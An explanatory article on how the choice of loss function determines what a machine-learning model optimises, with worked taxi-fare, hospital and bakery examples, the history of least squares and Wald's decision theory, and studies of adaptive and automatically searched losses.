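# How the choice of loss function determines what a machine-learning model is optimised for

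## What a loss function is and how training uses it

A loss function is a rule that takes a prediction and the correct answer and returns a number, which is larger the worse the match. To get a computer to tell one kind of tumour from another without writing out instructions, an engineer collects examples with their correct answers, picks a function with adjustable numbers in it (the model), and has the computer alter those numbers until the loss on the examples is small. The engineer chooses the loss function before training starts, and that choice determines what counts as a good prediction. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (Ciampiconi, Elwood and colleagues, 2023) describes 43 losses in wide use, and an engineer can also write a new one.

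### The training problem

The model $f_\theta$ is a function with adjustable numbers $\theta$, called parameters or weights. A model may have one parameter or many billions. It takes an input $x$, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, and returns a prediction $f_\theta(x)$. Each training example pairs an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, the recorded answer, which may be wrong. The loss $L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$ is a single number for one example.

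What an engineer would like to make small is the risk, the expected loss over the distribution $D$ that future examples will come from:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows $D$. Training works instead with the average loss on the $N$ examples at hand, the empirical risk, and the search for parameters that make this average smallest goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation. Most practical versions add a penalty $\rho(\theta)$ on the parameters themselves, with a number $\lambda$ to set its weight. The whole training problem is then

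$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \lambda\,\rho(\theta)$$

and the expression after "min" is the training objective.

If a model is chosen without using the examples, its average loss on them approaches the risk as the number of examples grows. But training uses those same examples to choose the model, so the training loss usually understates the risk. *From Horner's rule to neural networks* (Pareschi, 2026) shows this with polynomials. As the degree increases, the curve fits the training points more closely, but the loss on validation data (examples not used for fitting) may start to rise once the curve follows the noise.

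### One step of training

Suppose a model predicts a taxi fare from the distance, with one parameter $w$, the price in euros per kilometre, so that $f_w(x) = wx$. The training data contains three rides: 1 km for 3 euros, 2 km for 6 euros, and another 2 km for 2 euros. Training starts at $w = 1$, with squared error as the loss, and uses the 6-euro ride first.

1. Predict. The model returns $1 \times 2 = 2$ euros.
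2. Compute the loss. It is $(2 - 6)^2 = 16$.
3. Take the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as $w$ changes. The derivative of $(wx - y)^2$ with respect to $w$ is $2(wx - y)x$, here $2 \times (-4) \times 2 = -16$. The minus sign means that a slightly higher $w$ would lower the loss.
4. Update the parameter. The rule is $w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \times \text{gradient}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.05$, $w$ becomes $1 + 0.8 = 1.8$.

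The prediction for that ride is now 3.60 euros and the loss is 5.76. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) points out that such a step lowers the loss whenever the gradient is not zero and the learning rate is small enough. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.3$, the step overshoots to $w = 5.8$, which gives a prediction of 11.60 euros and a loss of 31.36, almost twice the starting loss.

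Standard gradient descent uses the average gradient over all the examples. At $w = 1$ this is about $-6.67$. The 2-euro ride has a gradient of zero because the model already predicts its price exactly. Repeated steps with a small learning rate bring $w$ to $19/9$, about 2.11, where the average gradient is zero. To save computation, large models are trained on a few random examples at each step, which is called stochastic gradient descent. Each step requires a derivative for every parameter, and backpropagation computes these by applying the chain rule backwards through the network, from the loss to the weights.

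The loss affects the update only through its slope. Replacing squared error with absolute error changes the slope for the 6-euro ride at $w = 1$ from $-16$ to $-2$, so the same learning rate moves $w$ only to 1.1.

### Five common losses

The task is regression when the label is a quantity, such as a fare, and classification when the label is one of a set of classes. With two classes, the label $y$ can be $+1$ or $-1$, and the model can output a score $s$, also called a logit, whose sign gives the predicted class. The product $sy$, called the margin, is positive when the prediction is correct. The formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts the score into a probability for the class $+1$. In the table, $p_y$ is the model's probability for the correct class, and the logarithm is natural.

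| Loss | Formula | Example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $(f - y)^2$ | prediction 2, label 6 | 16 |
| Absolute error | $\lvert f - y \rvert$ | prediction 2, label 6 | 4 |
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p_y$ | score 0.4, label $-1$, so $p_y = 0.401$ | 0.913 |
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1 - sy)$ | score 0.4, label $-1$ | 1.4 |
| 0-1 | 1 if $sy < 0$, otherwise 0 | score 0.4, label $-1$ | 1 |

If the label had been $+1$, the score of 0.4 would have put the example in the right class, and the 0-1 loss would have been 0. The hinge loss would still have been 0.6, because it reaches zero only once the margin reaches 1. The cross-entropy would have been 0.513, because it approaches zero only as the probability of the correct class approaches 1.

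The average of the 0-1 loss is the error rate, which many people would first think to minimise when training a classifier. Gradient descent can't minimise it, because a small change in the parameters hardly ever moves a score across zero. The slope is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and the update rule leaves the parameters unchanged. This is why people use surrogate losses such as hinge and cross-entropy, which are easier to minimise.

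Cross-entropy extends to any number of classes. The model outputs one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the first class is the correct one, the loss is $-\log 0.665 = 0.408$.

The same neural network can be used for regression or classification. Ciampiconi and colleagues set up both tasks with the same parameterised model, and the tasks differ only in what the outputs represent and which loss is applied to them. Suppose a network's single output is 3 for an example whose label is 1. Under squared error, the label is a quantity and the slope of the loss with respect to the output is $2(3 - 1) = 4$, so the update pushes the output down towards 1. Under cross-entropy, the label is the name of a class, and the output is a score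 that already corresponds to a probability of 0.953 for that class. The slope is $0.953 - 1 = -0.047$, so the update pushes the output further up, moving the parameters in the opposite direction even though the layers, weights and recorded label are the same.

### Three choices in one objective

The training objective involves three separate choices: the loss on each example, how the losses are combined across examples, and the penalty. In the taxi fare example, each choice affects the answer.

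Minimising the average squared error gives a best price of 2.11 euros per kilometre. Minimising the average absolute error gives 3.00, which fits two of the three rides exactly despite the error on the third. If the engineer minimises the largest error instead, the best price is 2.00, at which both 2 km rides are off by 2 euros and no ride is off by more. Adding the penalty $w^2$ with $\lambda = 1$ to the average squared error lowers the best price from 2.11 to 1.58.

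Pareschi warns against treating squared error as a neutral default and calls the loss "a modelling choice" rather than an implementation detail. Averaging the loss should not be treated as a neutral default either. Statistical decision theorists have judged procedures by their mean loss since the mid-twentieth century. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) offers only a conjecture about why, and develops an alternative that compares whole distributions of losses. In machine learning, the average is practical because a random batch of examples gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient, which is not true of the maximum loss.

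Penalties are mostly used to limit overfitting, where a model fits noise, as the polynomials did. A penalty on the squares of the weights shrinks them all, while a penalty on their absolute values can make some of them exactly zero, which in effect drops inputs from the model. Engineers also add loss terms for other purposes, each multiplied by its own weight. According to *You Only Train Once* (2025), the standard practice is to try several fixed values for these weights and keep those that do best on validation data, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of terms.

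### Loss and evaluation metric

The evaluation metric, which people use to judge the finished model, can differ from the loss. It doesn't need a gradient, so it can be the error rate or the money a bank loses on bad loans. Some measures are useful only as evaluation metrics. For example, the mean bias error, which is the average of label minus prediction, shows whether a model's predictions are too high or too low overall. Few people would train on it, because large errors in opposite directions cancel.

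The loss and the metric can rank two models differently. Suppose classifier A gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.51 on each of four examples, and classifier B gives it 0.99 on three of them and 0.40 on the fourth. A makes no mistakes and B makes one. Yet A's average cross-entropy is 0.673 and B's is 0.237, so training on cross-entropy would favour B, while a user who counts mistakes would choose A.

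### Where the idea comes from

Least squares is much older than machine learning. It was first published in 1805, in an appendix to Legendre's work on the orbits of comets, according to the historical page *Carl Friedrich Gauss*, which also quotes Gauss's claim in 1809 to have used the principle since 1795. Legendre offered no justification for it, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes. Gauss's 1809 treatise was the first to treat the method in terms of probability, according to the Mathematical Reviews notice of *Gauss's first argument for least squares*; he derived it from a normal distribution of errors. In the 1820s he preferred a different argument, which started from an overall measure of loss and led to what is now the Gauss-Markov theorem. As *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) states the theorem, least squares has the smallest variance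 among unbiased linear estimators when the individual errors are unbiased and independent. The modern statement also requires errors of equal variance. Laplace worked with the absolute size of the error. In 1774, as *Abductive Inference and C. S. Peirce* (2021) recounts, he postulated that the frequency of an error is an exponential function of its magnitude, whatever its sign. This is a probability distribution, not a loss, but its negative logarithm is the absolute error up to a scale and a constant, and Laplace later looked for the estimates with the smallest expected absolute error.

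The statistician Abraham Wald made the loss a general, separate part of the theory. His 1939 version, which he called a weight function, was zero at the true value and positive elsewhere. Spanos (2012), in *Why the Decision-Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference*, quotes Wald's remark that the "best" procedure "will depend only on the weight function of the errors". Spanos objects to this because he holds that the purpose of inference is to learn the true value, and a rule can be optimal for some loss without serving that purpose well.

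By the time of Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the weight function could assign any non-negative loss to each pairing of a decision with a true state of the world. One of his examples is a factory lot with an unknown proportion $p$ of defective units, where $p_0$ is the proportion at which acceptance and rejection are equally good. Accepting a bad lot costs $c_1(p - p_0)$ and rejecting a good one costs $c_2(p_0 - p)$. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on what each mistake costs the buyer, not on the data from the lot, so Wald treated the weight function as "a datum of the problem", given before the analysis starts. Where numerical losses were hard to assign, he allowed a "simple" weight function that takes only the values 0 and 1, such as the 0-1 loss. His risk also included the expected cost of collecting the data, which the machine-learning definition leaves out.

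### In what sense the loss is a hyperparameter

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A hyperparameter is a setting fixed outside the training run. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) uses the word for anything one can control to affect learning, with the learning rate as a leading example. By that definition the loss is a hyperparameter too, and some practitioners treat it as one. *Euclid preparation. LXVIII. Extracting physical parameters from galaxies with machine learning* (2025), an astronomy paper written ahead of data from the Euclid space telescope, lists its loss, mean squared error, among the network's settings and reports that it worked best for the problem. It then introduces the learning rate as "another important hyper-parameter".

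The loss nevertheless determines what training searches for, while the learning rate affects how the search proceeds. With averaged squared error on the three taxi rides, a learning rate of 0.05 brings $w$ from 1 to within 0.01 of its final value in 14 steps, and a rate of 0.1 does so in 6. At rates above one third, each step overshoots by more than the last, and $w$ never settles. No learning rate makes $w$ settle at 3.00, the best price under absolute error, because 3.00 does not minimise the squared error. The distinction is less sharp in a large network, where many settings of the weights fit the data equally well and the learning rate can influence which of them training reaches.

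Choosing a loss also differs from choosing a learning rate, because an engineer can compare two learning rates by the training loss each one reaches but cannot compare two losses this way. A price of 2.11 gives an average squared error of 2.96 and an average absolute error of 1.63, while a price of 3.00 gives 5.33 and 1.33. Each price has the lower error under the loss that produced it, and the two losses are in different units, so comparing them requires a third measure, which somebody also has to choose. *Code generation for solving and differentiating through convex optimization problems* (2025) describes the usual two-level arrangement: for any given hyperparameters, training finds the weights that minimise the training objective, and a separate validation loss on other data then ranks the hyperparameters.

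## Why a person sets the loss before training

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the loss small. If the optimiser could also change the loss, it could make the loss small without improving any predictions. The loss can't be determined from the training data alone either, because the data include the right answers but not how bad each kind of wrong answer would be.

### What happens when training can change the loss

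If the squared error in the taxi fare example were multiplied by a factor $k \ge 0$, and gradient descent adjusted $k$ together with the price $w$, the objective would be smallest at $k = 0$, where the loss is zero for every price. The slope with respect to $w$ would also be zero there, so $w$ would stop changing. The same argument applies to any family of non-negative losses that includes one that is zero for every prediction, because choosing that loss minimises the average loss whatever the weights are.

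Even if the family excludes the zero loss, training can lower the loss without improving the prediction. Suppose the residual $r$ (the difference between prediction and label) is 3, and the loss is $r^2/(2s^2)$, where training can adjust the scale $s$. No finite $s$ makes this loss zero, but a larger $s$ always makes it smaller. It falls from 4.5 at $s = 1$ to 0.00045 at $s = 100$, while the prediction is still wrong by 3. The slope with respect to the prediction falls from 3 to 0.0003, so the weights hardly move any more.

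Adding $\log s$ to the loss penalises a large scale. For a residual of 3, the total is 4.5 at $s = 1$, 1.60 at $s = 3$ and 4.61 at $s = 100$. Its derivative with respect to $s$ is $-r^2/s^3 + 1/s$, which is zero when $s$ equals the size of the residual. The $\log s$ term comes from treating the loss as the negative logarithm of a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The area under the curve must be one, so a wider curve must be lower.

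When several residuals share one scale, the best $s$ is their root mean square, which is 1.72 for the three taxi rides. The best price remains 2.11 euros per kilometre, because dividing all the squared errors by the same number does not change which price minimises their sum. Training therefore estimates how large the errors are without changing what counts as a good price.

The logarithm also makes it possible to lower the loss by shrinking $s$, without improving the predictions. When a residual is exactly zero, the loss falls without limit as $s$ approaches zero, because $\log s$ does. If each ride had its own scale, a price of 3.00 would fit two of the rides exactly, and their scales could keep shrinking towards zero. Engineers prevent this by setting a minimum for $s$.

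### A loss that learns its own shape

Barron (2017), in *A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function*, went further and let training adjust the shape of the loss as well as its scale. The conference version appeared in 2019. His formula has a shape parameter $\alpha$ and a scale $c$:

$$\rho(r, \alpha, c) = \frac{|\alpha - 2|}{\alpha}\left(\left(\frac{(r/c)^2}{|\alpha - 2|} + 1\right)^{\alpha/2} - 1\right)$$

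At $\alpha = 2$ (taken as a limit), this loss is half the squared error, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is a smoothed absolute error. As $\alpha$ decreases further, large residuals have less influence on the weights.

Lowering $\alpha$ never raises the loss on any residual. With $c = 1$, a residual of 3 gives a loss of 4.50 at $\alpha = 2$ and only 0.99 as $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity. If training minimised $\rho$ over both the weights and $\alpha$, it would therefore lower $\alpha$ as far as allowed. To prevent this, Barron turns the loss into a probability density by dividing $e^{-\rho}$ by the area under it, $Z(\alpha)$, and trains on the negative logarithm of that density. With $c$ fixed, this adds a normalising term, $\log Z(\alpha)$, to the loss.

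| $\alpha$ | Loss at residual 3 | $\log Z(\alpha)$ | Total at residual 3 | Total at residual 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.50 | 0.92 | 5.42 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 1.19 | 3.35 | 1.19 |
| 0 | 1.70 | 1.49 | 3.20 | 1.49 |

A low $\alpha$ now reduces the loss on large errors but increases it on small ones, and the data determine which effect is larger. With ten perfect predictions and one error of 3, the total loss is lower at $\alpha = 2$ than at $\alpha = 0$ (14.6 against 18.1). If the error is 10 instead, the total loss is lower at $\alpha = 0$ (20.3 against 60.1).

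The method still needs limits that training does not set. The area $Z(\alpha)$ is infinite when $\alpha$ is below 0, so Barron restricts $\alpha$ to a range that starts at 0. Where he also learns $c$, he gives it a minimum of $10^{-8}$. *Adaptive Robust Kernels for Non-Linear Least Squares Problems* (2020) treats $\alpha$ as an unknown in the same way. *An Adaptive Graduated Nonconvexity Loss Function for Robust Nonlinear Least Squares Solutions* (2023) describes an extension that allows negative values of $\alpha$ by cutting the area off at a bound $\tau$, which is another hyperparameter. Barron's loss is still in use, for example in *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Robust Learning under Non-Gaussian Noise with Adaptive Log-Correntropy Loss* (2026) learns the shape and scale of a different loss together with the network, and it also keeps the scale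 between a minimum and a maximum to avoid degenerate values.

Barron tested the adaptive loss on a network that estimates depth from single photographs. The average error fell from 0.398 with the original loss to 0.332, about 17%. Much of this drop came from applying the new loss to wavelet coefficients (a description of the image by patterns at several scales) instead of to pixel colours. With wavelets and the shape fixed at $\alpha = 1$, which is close to the original absolute error, the average error was 0.356. The best fixed shape reduced it to 0.349, and learning the shape reduced it to 0.332.

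### The data do not record which errors matter

A normalising term lets the data determine how common large errors are. How much harm an error does is a separate matter. Take a medical test for which a model returns the probability $p$ that a patient has a disease. A cost matrix lists the cost of each combination of decision and truth, here with invented numbers:

| Decision | Patient is ill | Patient is healthy |
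|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 0 |
| Second blood test | 0 | 1 |
| Surgery | 0 | 25 |

Suppose one hospital follows up a positive result with a second blood test, and another, treating a different disease, can only follow up with surgery. Both assign a loss of 50 to a missed case, but a false alarm has a loss of 1 at the first hospital and 25 at the second. For a patient whose probability of disease is $p = 0.10$, doing nothing has an expected loss of $0.10 \times 50 = 5$. The blood test has an expected loss of $0.90 \times 1 = 0.9$ and surgery $0.90 \times 25 = 22.5$, so only the first hospital should act. In general, acting has the lower expected loss when $p$ exceeds the loss for a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses for a false alarm and a miss. This threshold is $1/51$, about 0.02, for the blood test and $25/75$, about 0.33, for surgery. A hospital that counted both kinds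 of mistake equally would act only above 0.50.

All three rules can use the same probabilities from the same model. A table of patients' measurements and diagnoses gives no reason to prefer one rule over another, which is why Wald took his cost constants from the buyer and not from the factory lot. A hospital could add to the data the bills and the years of life lost after each past mistake, but somebody would still have to decide how many euros a year of life is worth.

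If the model's probabilities are accurate, the engineer can train on cross-entropy and let each hospital decide afterwards how heavily to weigh each kind of error. The training loss still matters when the model is too simple, or the examples too few, for the probabilities to be accurate for every patient, because it then affects which patients get the less accurate ones. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper from engineers in aviation, rail and car manufacturing, lists the loss and the performance metrics among the choices that someone has to make before a model can learn. The engineers note that every such choice introduces a bias, and they regard these biases as inherent to learning.

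### Choosing a loss by validation

As the taxi fare example showed, an engineer can't choose between two loss functions by comparing their values on the training data. Even for one loss function and one model, the value depends on the units. Recording fares in cents instead of euros multiplies the squared error by 10,000, though the predicted fares are the same.

The usual solution is to train one model with each candidate loss and compare the models on validation data with a single metric. The choice of metric can reverse the result. Suppose two models return only "ill" or "healthy", and the validation set contains 100 patients, 10 of them ill. Model X misses 4 ill patients and raises 2 false alarms. Model Y misses 1 ill patient and raises 12 false alarms.

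| Validation metric | Model X | Model Y | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of mistakes | 6 | 13 | X |
| Cost with a second blood test | 202 | 62 | Y |
| Cost with surgery | 250 | 350 | X |

Many researchers choose a loss without comparing alternatives. Janocha and Czarnecki observed in *On Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks in Classification* (2017) that deep-learning researchers varied almost every other part of their systems but nearly always used cross-entropy for classification. Dräger and Dunkelau (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Loss Function Variation in Deep Learning for Classification*, called this habit dogmatic and argued that engineers should tune the loss like any other hyperparameter. They trained networks on six data sets with four losses: squared error, absolute error, cross-entropy and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability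 distribution is from another. For each combination of data set and loss, they tried 30 settings of the learning rate and weight penalty, kept the one with the best validation accuracy, and averaged the test accuracy of six full training runs.

They found that the Kullback-Leibler divergence did best on four of the six data sets, and recommended using it more. The recommendation does not follow, because the divergence and the cross-entropy were the same function in this study. The divergence equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the label, and every label in the study gave all its probability to one class, so its entropy was zero. The two losses therefore had the same gradients, yet their reported accuracies were 70.05% and 78.13% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 76.62% and 69.21% on a set of printed characters. Repeated runs with the same settings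 differed far less, so the gaps most likely came from tuning each loss separately.

The study is a useful warning about validation because it shows that tuning alone can separate two identical losses by about 8 percentage points. A gap of that size between two different losses is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Some other results are more convincing. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the two identical losses were 1.87 points apart, while absolute error was 6.56 points behind cross-entropy. Trying several losses is still worthwhile, provided that each is tuned equally carefully.

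### Searching for a loss automatically

Several groups have had a computer write new loss functions, rather than only trying a few known ones. *Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization* (Gonzalez and Miikkulainen, 2019) introduced Genetic Loss Optimization (GLO), which works on two levels.

1. Generate 80 random formulas from the label, the prediction, the numbers 1 and −1, and operations such as addition, division and the logarithm.
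2. Train a network for a short time with each formula as its loss. This is the inner level.
3. Score each formula by the trained network's accuracy on validation data. This is the outer level. A formula that leaves out the label or the prediction scores zero, as does one that makes training break down.
4. Keep the six best formulas, and fill the next generation by splicing and altering formulas from the last one.
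5. After many generations, tune the numerical coefficients of the best formula in the same way, by validation accuracy.
6. Train new networks in full with the winner and measure their accuracy on test data.

The search does not settle on a loss that is always zero, because the candidate losses do not affect how the score is calculated. A network trained on the zero loss learns nothing and does badly on validation data. *Optimizing Loss Functions Through Multivariate Taylor Polynomial Parameterization* (Gonzalez and Miikkulainen, 2020) introduces the successor method, TaylorGLO, which describes each loss by the eight coefficients of a polynomial and starts the search with all of them at zero. Ordinary training would end up at this zero loss if it could adjust the coefficients, but the outer score moves the search away from it.

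On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, GLO found a loss that Gonzalez and Miikkulainen named Baikal. Ten networks trained with it had a mean test accuracy of 99.33%, against 98.99% with cross-entropy, and tuning the coefficients raised this to 99.47%, which is about half as many errors as with cross-entropy. For two classes, with probability $p$ on the correct one, the Baikal loss is proportional to

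$$-\log p + \frac{1}{p} - \log(1 - p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $2p^2 = 1$, so the loss is smallest at $p = 0.707$. It is higher at $p = 0.99$ than at $p = 0.5$, so it penalises a confident correct answer more than a completely uncertain one. *Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning* (2020) attributes the gain in accuracy to regularisation, because the loss keeps the network from fitting the training labels too closely.

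However, the outputs are less accurate as probabilities. A network that minimised the Baikal loss exactly would give a patient who is certainly healthy a 29% probability of illness, because the formula is symmetric between the classes. The hospital with the cheap blood test orders it for any patient above 2%, so it would test everyone. It could convert the outputs back into usable probabilities, but only if somebody noticed the problem. Validation accuracy does not reveal it, because the predicted class is still right.

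TaylorGLO's gains depend heavily on the network. The table gives average test accuracies over ten models, in percent:

| Task and network | Cross-entropy | TaylorGLO loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 98.99 | 99.51 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 76.38 | 79.01 |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN-C | 89.65 | 92.71 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet 16-8 | 95.28 | 95.58 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet 28-5 | 95.56 | 95.48 |

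The two weaker networks on CIFAR-10 gained about 3 points, and the strongest gained nothing. That would make sense if the new losses work mainly by reducing overfitting, because a network that already generalises well has less to gain.

Later searches replaced random alterations with proposals from a language model. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and Holt (2024) repeatedly prompted a model to write losses for training language models on people's preferences between answers, and showed it how earlier proposals had performed. The best result, DiscoPOP, blends a logistic and an exponential loss, and also did well on tasks the search had not used. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that DiscoPOP's search optimised the loss directly on the final task. That paper's method instead searches on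 MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and then transfers the result to language models.

Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *EvoMU*, applied the idea to unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained language model while keeping the rest. A small language model with 4 billion parameters wrote 65 candidate losses per search. The search scored each loss by averaging measures of how much the model trained with it had forgotten and how useful that model remained. In a test on hazardous biology, the winning loss left the model answering 75% of the dangerous questions wrongly, the same share as with SimNPO, one of the strongest losses designed by people. Its accuracy on general knowledge was 53%, against 44% for SimNPO and 65% before unlearning. Results on TOFU, a benchmark built on invented authors, were mixed. When 5% of the authors had to be forgotten, EvoMU's overall utility was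 0.65, against 0.58 for the best earlier loss. At 10%, Batorski and Swoboda claim the highest utility, but their table gives 0.58 for EvoMU and 0.59 for an older loss, which made the model forget much less.

Meng and Pei (2026), in *Distribution-Free Pretraining of Classification Losses via Evolutionary Dynamics*, searched for a loss function without using real data. Their loss is a small neural network that takes predicted probabilities and a label and returns a number. They generate random pairs of predictions and labels, then run an evolutionary search that favours network weights giving a higher number to whichever prediction puts less probability on the correct class. The resulting network replaces cross-entropy in ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the learned loss raised accuracy from 87.6% to 91.1% with a small residual network and from 92.5% to 93.9% with a larger one.

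The source of this gain is unclear. Cross-entropy already puts every pair of predictions in the required order, so the ordering cannot explain why the learned loss does better. Multiplying all the losses by a large number also improves the score, because it widens the gaps between them. Multiplying a loss has much the same effect on training as raising the learning rate, and the comparison used the same learning rate for both losses.

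### When the search selects noise

A search that keeps the highest-scoring of many candidate losses favours those whose scores were raised by chance. If 50 equally good losses were measured with independent errors that had a standard deviation of 0.004, the best would look about 0.009 better than the average. In *EvoRank*, Patel and Patel (2026) tested how much this matters in practice. They had a language model rewrite the training objective of a hotel-search ranking system and judged each version by NDCG@10, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how well the system places the best matches among the top ten results.

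The scores rose steadily on the data used for selection. On about 60,000 new searches, the best evolved objective beat its starting point by 0.0002, which is indistinguishable from zero ($p = 0.76$). A random search with the same budget did as well or better, and an ordinary objective with well-tuned settings beat them all. Patel and Patel explained the failure by the uncertainty in the scores. Most components of the evolved objectives changed the score by less than 0.005, while each measurement had an uncertainty of 0.007 to 0.009. When they scored on 6,000 searches instead of 1,600, the uncertainty halved and the gain on new data tripled, though it remained small.

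They then let the same method change the input features and how the models were combined, as well as the loss. This time about 70% of the gain carried over to new data, and the best version scored 0.4352 against 0.4296 for the tuned baseline. In this application, then, the loss was the wrong thing to search over. When they trained on the full data set, all the objectives ended within 0.001 of one another.

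The finding comes from a single 2013 data set and does not invalidate the earlier results. GLO's improvement on MNIST held up on separate test images over ten training runs, so it was not luck of this kind. EvoMU is more open to such luck, because the measures used to select its losses come from the same benchmarks as its reported results. In its favour, the loss found on TOFU also worked on the hazardous-biology test, but it did badly on a benchmark that requires a model to forget whole news articles.

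### How much a person still decides

In every search above, a person still chose the outer objective, and that choice affects which loss is preferred. Batorski and Swoboda gave forgetting and usefulness equal weight. In the hazardous-biology test, the loss found for that task scored 0.75 on forgetting and 0.53 on general knowledge, while the loss carried over from TOFU scored 0.67 and 0.62. Someone who weighted forgetting twice as heavily as knowledge would prefer the first loss, but the reverse weighting would favour the second. Outer objectives can also conflict. Baikal, which won on accuracy, gives a higher loss to a correct answer at a predicted probability of 0.99 than at 0.71, and Meng and Pei penalise this behaviour.

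Adding a third level to learn the outer objective would create the same problem at the new level. If a search could change the score used to rank its candidates, it could choose a score that gives every candidate full marks, just as training with an adjustable loss can choose a loss that is always zero. However many levels there are, the optimisation has to leave some criterion fixed.

Even so, it is not always literally true that a person sets the loss before training. Nobody chose the Baikal loss, and it is hard to imagine an engineer writing a loss that is lower for an undecided prediction than for a confident correct one. Requiring high validation accuracy did not determine its shape. Something outside the training run still has to fix the loss, or at least the family of losses and the limits within which training may vary it. A person can leave that job to a search, but is then responsible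 for the score the search optimises.

An advantage of letting a search choose the loss is that the score used to compare losses, like any evaluation metric, can be one that gradient descent could not minimise directly, such as a hospital's own cost matrix. However, the hospital would need many validation patients. With only 10 ill patients in the validation set, one additional miss adds 50 to the total cost, as much as 50 needless blood tests, so the search could easily choose a loss by luck.

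## What each loss asks the model to predict

In the taxi fare example, two rides of the same distance cost 6 euros and 2 euros. A model that receives only the distance has to return one number for both rides, so it can't be right both times. Most real data are like this, because the inputs rarely determine the label. The best prediction for an input $x$ is then the one with the smallest expected loss over the labels that can occur with it:

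$$f^*(x) = \arg\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f, Y) \mid X = x\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the label, treated as random. Different losses have different minimisers, so changing the loss can change the predictions no matter how many training examples there are.

A model reaches $f^*(x)$ at every input only if it is flexible enough. The average fare for 2 km is 4 euros, and a model trained with squared error would predict exactly that if it could set the 2 km fare independently. If it must use a single price per kilometre, it predicts 4.22 euros, because the 1 km ride raises that price. The following examples derive the minimisers for a model that can set each prediction freely.

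### Four answers from the same labels

Suppose a bakery wants to predict how many cakes its customers will ask for on a Monday. On five Mondays with identical inputs, they asked for 2, 2, 3, 5 and 13, and the bakery treats these five outcomes as equally likely. The table gives the average loss of four predictions. The quantile loss at 0.9 adds 0.9 for each cake the prediction is too low by and 0.1 for each cake it is too high by.

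| Loss | Predict 2 | Predict 3 | Predict 5 | Predict 13 | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 26.2 | 21.2 | 17.2 | 81.2 | 5, the mean |
| Absolute error | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 3, the median |
| 0-1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2, the mode |
| Quantile loss at 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 13, the 0.9 quantile |

For squared error, the derivative of $\mathbb{E}(f - Y)^2$ with respect to $f$ is $2(f - \mathbb{E}Y)$, which is zero when $f$ is the mean of $Y$.

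The median minimises total absolute error. Raising the prediction $f$ slightly increases the loss on each label below $f$ and reduces the loss on each label above it by the same amount, so the total is lowest when equally many labels lie on each side. With an even number of labels, every value between the middle two is equally good.

The expected 0-1 loss is one minus the probability that the label equals $f$, so the best prediction is the most common label. (A scheme that also gives credit for declining to answer can change the best answer again.)

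The mean preserves totals. Five predictions of 5 add up to the 25 cakes that customers wanted, while five predictions of 3 add up to only 15, so a bakery ordering flour for the month needs the mean. The median is less sensitive to extreme values, which matters when some labels are wrong. If the busiest Monday had brought 30 orders instead of 13, the median would still be 3, but the mean would rise to 8.4. The median also stays the same if an engineer trains on the logarithm of the label, as people often do with skewed quantities, and then converts the prediction back. Absolute error still gives 3, but squared error gives 3.79. None of the four numbers shows how much demand varies, since five Mondays with 5 orders each would have the same mean.

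### When one kind of error costs more

Suppose each missed sale costs the bakery 9 euros and each unsold cake costs 1 euro. Let $c_u$ be the cost of under-predicting by one unit and $c_o$ the cost of over-predicting by one, and let $F(f)$ be the probability that the label is at most $f$. For a continuous label, raising $f$ slightly costs $c_o F(f)$ per unit and saves $c_u(1 - F(f))$. The two are equal when

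$$F(f) = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o} = \frac{9}{9 + 1} = 0.9$$

so the best prediction is the 0.9 quantile. With separate labels, as here, it is the smallest label at which $F$ reaches 0.9. At 5 cakes $F$ is only 0.8, so the answer is 13. The quantile loss is the bakery's cost divided by 10. Baking 13 cakes costs an average of 8 euros per Monday in waste, while baking the mean costs 16 euros, nearly all of it in missed sales.

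This is the hospital's threshold rule applied to one cake at a time. Another cake is worth baking if the probability of selling it exceeds $1/(1 + 9) = 0.10$. The thirteenth sells on one Monday in five, so it is worth baking, but a fourteenth would never sell. The answer depends entirely on the single busiest day, which is a common weakness of high quantiles. If a missed sale cost 4 euros instead of 9, every number from 5 to 13 would have the same average cost.

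Weighting squared errors 9 to 1 gives an expectile, not the 0.9 quantile. For the bakery, the expectile is 9.92, a weighted mean in which the one label above the prediction counts nine times. It would be the right prediction if the cost of a missed sale grew with the number already missed that day.

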